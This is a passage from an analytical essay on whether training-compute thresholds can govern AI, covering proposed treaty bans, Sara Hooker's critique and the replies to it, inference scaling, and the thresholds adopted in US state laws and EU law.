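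They also say that smaller developers catch up if a task has a ceiling beyond which better models are no more useful, and that the head start disappears if the leader publishes its weights. In some fields, a better model may not be enough for defence. For example, even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Some dangerous tools may never need a large training run. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and similar tools could help somebody design a biological weapon.

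A treaty that capped training compute would shorten the leaders' head start, because they could no longer outspend everyone else on a training run, and more developers could afford to train up to the cap as chips became cheaper. Pilz and colleagues' argument therefore works better for thresholds that trigger oversight than for thresholds that forbid larger runs.

### Lowering the limit

Advocates of a ban accept that a fixed limit would fail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about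 $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

The treaty's technical body could lower these numbers as methods improved. In an emergency its director could do so immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to it.

The treaty would have to lower its limits on FLOP and on cluster size together. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so cheating with an undeclared cluster is slow. If better methods cut the compute needed by 3× a year, the ban might have to fall from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP after 2.1 years, or after one year at 10×. Sixteen undeclared H100s could then break the ban in 73 days. To make a violation take two years again, the treaty would have to cover anyone with two H100s, or roughly $60,000 worth of chips.

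Small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think governments can easily locate data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. If the smallest cluster that inspectors need to find shrinks as fast as the compute requirement, it goes from 10,000 chips to 100 in 4.2 years with a threefold annual fall, and in two years with a tenfold one. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

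Developers could also spread a single training run over many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists distributed training of this kind and algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well. Their draft covers work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, work on distributed training that would let developers avoid monitored facilities, and the design of more efficient AI chips, but not research on particular applications such as medical diagnosis. Developers could use only approved methods in any run above 10^22 FLOP. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. He considers continued algorithmic progress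 almost impossible to reverse.

There are nuclear precedents for limiting the spread of technical knowledge. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private researchers produced it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work. But nuclear secrecy was only a secondary safeguard, since a state with a warhead design still needs fissile material. A better AI training method directly weakens a treaty's compute limits, because it reduces the compute a capability needs.

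Inspectors would verify the restrictions by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people do the work. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. They concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could escape notice, particularly if they were working on an entirely different approach to AI. Barnett notes that states may also refuse to open classified research programmes. Their rivals could not then rule out secret work.

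Verification would be easier if the benefits of the most valuable ideas appeared only in large runs, because a small secret team would struggle to recognise them. Gains from better data would make verification harder, because a team can filter text or generate synthetic examples with models that the treaty allows everyone to keep running. The draft requires approval for data work, but only for runs above 10^22 FLOP.

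Restricting research would also have serious drawbacks, and even Scher and colleagues say it is normally a bad idea. A method that reduces the compute needed to train a medical model may work just as well for a general one, so officials would have to decide whether to allow a lot of research by people with no interest in superintelligence.

Interviews and employment records are of little use if AI systems do the research. Barnett warns that a model able to automate research could speed up algorithmic progress through inference alone. He lists the companies' race to build such models as one of the trends that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how far off such models are, and cite independent experts whose median forecasts range from 2028 to 2033.

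A shortage of compute might hold back automated researchers too, if they need large runs to test their ideas. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho calls the evidence for this shaky and thinks automated researchers might find ways around the shortage. If they did, a treaty would also need the more invasive controls on inference that Scher and colleagues hope to avoid by getting an agreement first.

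## Sara Hooker's case against compute thresholds, and the replies

Every limit on training runs assumes that training compute is a usable sign of danger. The computer scientist Sara Hooker attacked that assumption in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024). She was then head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the language model developer Cohere. She criticized two fixed thresholds, 10^26 FLOP in the US executive order and 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, above which a model attracted extra reporting and scrutiny. Cohere used her essay as the technical basis for *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers. The company had a commercial interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

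Hooker was writing about ordinary regulation, not treaties, but most of her objections also apply to a treaty modelled on nuclear control, because it would need a reliable compute threshold.

### Why compute may be a poor guide

Hooker begins with small models that beat large ones. Aya 23 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B, which has 22 times as many. Llama-3 8B also easily outperforms Falcon 180B. She also tracked the best models with no more than 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard of open models, and found that their average score rose from 38.59 percent to 77.15 percent in two years. She credits better data and techniques such as instruction training, distillation and step-by-step reasoning, which add little or nothing to the count of training FLOP.

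She also questions whether anyone can predict what a larger model will be able to do. Developers rely on scaling laws, formulas fitted to past training runs that relate compute to a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. But loss is a poor guide to the specific abilities a regulator cares about, such as whether the model can help make a pathogen. Researchers also often fit these formulas to fewer than 100 models. Hooker grants that some abilities are easier to predict. Code generation, for example, has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute.

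Later work mostly supports her on this. Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance on particular tasks scaled predictably in only 39 percent of cases. Small changes to an experiment could alter the pattern completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found that even estimates of scaling laws for loss were hard to reproduce, and that they were unreliable when derived from small models.

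It is hard to justify any particular threshold if nobody can say which abilities arrive at which scale. Hooker found that none of the policies gave a reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a higher or lower number. When she wrote, no model in use exceeded the American threshold. The harms that researchers had tied to scale, such as producing toxic text and memorising private data, already appeared in far smaller models. She concluded that the thresholds were based on a belief about future dangers, and that governments should at least name those dangers.

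### What to count

Hooker sees some merit in FLOP as a unit, because the count does not depend on the brand of chip and cloud companies could probably estimate it for their customers. But the 2024 rules left a lot undefined. One developer may publish a partly trained model and another may continue the training, so somebody has to add up the compute used by different companies. Developers can also average several separately trained models into one, or chain models so that each handles the output of the last. It was unclear whether the total should cover one model or all of them.

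She raises the same question about mixture-of-experts models and recommends counting every "expert", or part of the network, rather than only the active ones. That problem looks easier than the others because training sends different tokens to different experts, and a count of all the operations performed already includes the work on each.

A single threshold also fails to account for differences between types of models. Biological models need much less compute than language models, so the executive order gave them a lower threshold of 10^23 operations. By the time of Hooker's essay, a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had exceeded it by a factor of six without posing an obviously new kind of risk. The lower threshold applied only to models trained primarily on biological sequence data, so a developer could keep that data below half of the total and be subject to the general threshold, which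 was a thousand times higher.

Better drafting could settle most of these questions, but not Hooker's complaint that FLOP counts leave out safety work. Two models with the same training compute get the same treatment, even if only one has learned to refuse dangerous requests.

### A threshold that moves

Hooker still wanted governments to single out some models for scrutiny. She proposed that auditors examine the 5 to 10 percent of models that rank highest each year on an index of several risk measures, with compute as at most one of them. The threshold would then move automatically. The European Union similarly defines the risk of poverty as an income below 60 percent of the median. If a government feared biological weapons, for example, the index would include tests of biological knowledge. She also asked for a standard method of counting FLOP and suggested comparing specialised models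 only with models of the same kind.

Her scheme would give regulators a steady supply of models to examine, including ones already in use, which would help new safety institutes build skill. But it would always select the top 10 percent, whether all the models are dangerous or none are. Someone also has to decide which models belong in the ranking, and a developer could push its main model down the list by releasing many better ones, or dilute the list with many trivial ones. Developers also cannot know before training where a model will rank, because nobody can run the tests yet.

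### Has scale stopped mattering?

Hooker mostly compares newer small models with older large ones, such as Aya 23, from 2024, with BLOOM, from 2022. These comparisons show how much methods improved in between, but they don't rule out that a larger model trained with 2024 methods would have been better still. They also use parameter counts, while the laws' thresholds are in compute, which is roughly proportional to parameters times training data. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion, so Llama-3 8B used about a fifth of Falcon's training compute with less than a twentieth of its parameters.

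GPT-5 is stronger evidence for Hooker's case than a small model overtaking another developer's old one, because it was OpenAI's new flagship. According to Epoch AI figures reported by Transformer, an online publication about AI policy, OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A threshold between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. The same article attributes the pause in scaling partly to the time it takes to build data centres and partly to the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to need more pre-training than GPT-4.5.

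The pause does not seem to have lasted across the industry. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the leading models were trained with roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. That is about 50 times the estimate for GPT-4.

Hooker took her argument further in a later essay. *On the Slow Death of Scaling* repeats the comparisons with Falcon and BLOOM and argues that future gains will come less from adding parameters than from inference, synthetic data and better ways for people to work with models. It also blames the faith in scale for marginalising universities and for leading companies to stop publishing their research. By then she had left Cohere and co-founded Adaption Labs, which TechCrunch describes as built on the idea that scaling language models has become inefficient.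 Diminishing returns are compatible with the growth to 10^27, since companies can keep buying compute while getting less for it. They also don't defeat a threshold meant to find the most capable models, which fails only if those models no longer tend to be the ones with the most compute.

### Compute as a first filter

The most detailed defence of thresholds was *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They published it in May 2024, before Hooker's essay, and replied to her in a revision that August. Heim and Koessler (2024) concede much of her premise. They say that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but that none of these correlations is perfect, so compute is only "a very crude proxy for risk".

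They think training compute is still the best way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Regulators need a number that developers can calculate cheaply and estimate before training starts, and that an outsider can check without seeing trade secrets. Test scores and user numbers come too late. Compute is also hard to game, because a developer who cuts it to stay below a threshold normally gets a worse model, whereas training a model to score poorly on a benchmark may not make it worse at anything else. Compute also tracks the cost of training, so a threshold spares small companies. In 2024 they estimated that renting chips would cost about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run, not including staff or experiments.

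Under their proposal, a model that crosses the threshold must be reported and evaluated, and the results determine which safety measures it needs. The European Union similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create, without assuming that every such platform is harmful. Heim and Koessler accuse Hooker of misrepresenting the AI rules, and their criticism has some merit. The AI Act only presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate smaller models on other grounds, including their capabilities and number of users. The Act therefore already had some of the flexibility Hooker wanted.

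Their advice on which compute to count has held up less well. They recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute, and at most about 14 percent in the large models that they knew of. They also acknowledged that post-training could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Excluding post-training is harder to defend now that developers train reasoning models with a lot of reinforcement learning after pre-training.

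In October 2024 Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that, without compute to narrow the field, regulators would have to require costly tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model. Start-ups could not afford this, though large companies could, and most of the tests would be on models that nobody had reason to fear. The argument is effective against critics who want to judge every model by its measured risk, but less so against Hooker. Her index could use cheap public benchmarks to choose the few models that get expensive tests, although somebody would still have to run the benchmarks on every model.

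The essay limits its claim to "anticipated" risks, meaning those from abilities that no model yet has, and argues that these abilities will probably appear first in the models with the most compute. Regulators could set a threshold just above the current generation, test any model that crosses it, and raise it if they find nothing dangerous. This supplies the justification that Hooker found missing, but only for a threshold near the frontier, not for any particular number. Some worry that developers could hide a large run by spreading it over many sites, but the essay replies that a company spending hundreds of millions on a model is unlikely to risk lying to the government about it.

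### More thinking, less training

Hooker's point about inference became much more important after September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that does better on hard problems if it reasons for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord worked out what this does to thresholds. Based on earlier studies, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimates that using ten times as much inference on a task often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. As a rule of thumb, he suggests:

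effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the normal inference compute would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Its training compute would still be below both the American and European thresholds.

The rule does not hold everywhere. Extra reasoning helps most with tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and many methods stop improving past a certain amount of inference. Ord expected that amount to grow, and noted that OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. The user also has to pay for the extra compute on every task, so a small group might afford it for a few important problems but not for everything.

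Regulators could count inference compute toward the threshold, as the Transformer essay suggests. Ord objects that the threshold would then depend on what each user does with a model as well as on the model itself. He considers a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models post-trained to benefit from long reasoning. That would cover more of the dangerous cases, but it would be more complicated and leave more room for dispute.

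Heavy use of inference also makes control easier in some ways. If each task takes 100 times as much computing, the chips that trained a model can run only a hundredth as many copies of it. Stolen or published weights are less useful because running them takes more chips. Limits on chips could therefore remain partly effective even if limits on training no longer work, although inference is easier than training to spread over many buildings.

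Developers can also use inference during training. A model that reasons at length can write better training data for the next one. This might restart the growth of pre-training and make thresholds more useful. Ord worries more about a possible loop in which developers boost a model with extra inference, train a new model to give the same answers without it, and repeat. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero mastered Go this way.

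### What lawmakers did

President Trump revoked the executive order, one of the two targets of Hooker's criticism, in January 2025, but American states have since reused its compute threshold. California's SB 53, passed later that year, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, contrary to Heim and Koessler's advice. Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new model, but according to the National Law Review, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

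SB 53 also has a procedure for revising its threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, with the first report due by 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. This falls short of the automatic adjustment Hooker wanted, but officials must at least reconsider the threshold.

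New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, combined the same 10^26 threshold with a training cost of about $100 million. It also covered models distilled from frontier ones if they cost at least $5 million. Governor Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. A Michigan bill described in the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* drops compute and covers anyone who has spent $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model. Spending is easier for a company to report, but the cost of a given training run falls as chips get cheaper, and inspectors can't measure spending by examining a data centre.

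The European Union kept its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. The AI Act allows the Commission to update the figure, but by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to doing so. Crossing the threshold has had more serious consequences since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

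A draft federal bill written by Anthropic, which leaked in October 2026, would use the same threshold, treating models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He later pointed out that the threshold is about 100 times below the frontier. Safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

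Hooker objected in 2024 that the thresholds covered almost no models in use, while Sacks objected two years later that the 10^25 threshold covered too many. Both objections arise because the thresholds are fixed while training runs keep growing. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models this growth would push past such thresholds. They assumed that total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that developers would use 30 to 40 percent of it to train released models. They then divided that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023.

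In April 2025 about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 (90 percent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). Some of these won't fall under European or American law because their developers will release them only elsewhere. But the forecast also excludes companies that modify another developer's model and may become responsible for the modified version.

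A threshold tied to the largest run so far would cover a much steadier number of models. If it covered every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, the median forecast is that it would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. This version of Hooker's moving threshold avoids having to rank models on an index, and a developer can tell in advance whether it applies. But it would exempt a model that would have counted as frontier a year or two earlier, even if the model is just as dangerous as it was then.

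### A filter and a ban

Defenders of compute thresholds mainly defend them as a filter. Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder a measure is, the milder its consequences should be. A developer whose harmless model is caught by the filter pays for some unnecessary tests, and other laws still apply to any dangerous model it misses. The Transformer essay says it would be foolish to use compute alone to decide whether a company may release a model.

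A treaty that bans training above a certain amount of compute, such as the draft with a limit of 10^24 FLOP, has no second stage to clear harmless models. Heim and Koessler would let compute alone trigger some precautions, provided that regulators can lift them when tests show they are unnecessary. Under a ban, nobody trains the models that such tests would examine, so it would be hard to discover that the limit is too low. A moving threshold that covers each year's largest runs does not help either. Regulators can always test those runs, but banning them every year would lower the permitted size indefinitely, regardless of the danger.

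Supporters of a ban can reply that testing comes too late if the first dangerous model could escape control or leak. Compute is the only proposed measure that inspectors can check before the model exists. The limit also only has to fall safely below the point where danger begins, which weakens Hooker's objection that nobody can predict where that point is. But greater uncertainty would require a wider margin, so the treaty would forbid more harmless work.

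Algorithmic progress shrinks that margin every year, and extra inference can shrink it a lot at once. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, performs like one a thousand times larger. By his rule of thumb, a model given 10,000 times the normal inference would need a training limit of about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP to keep its performance from exceeding the 10^24 level. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored, could do that much training in little more than a day.
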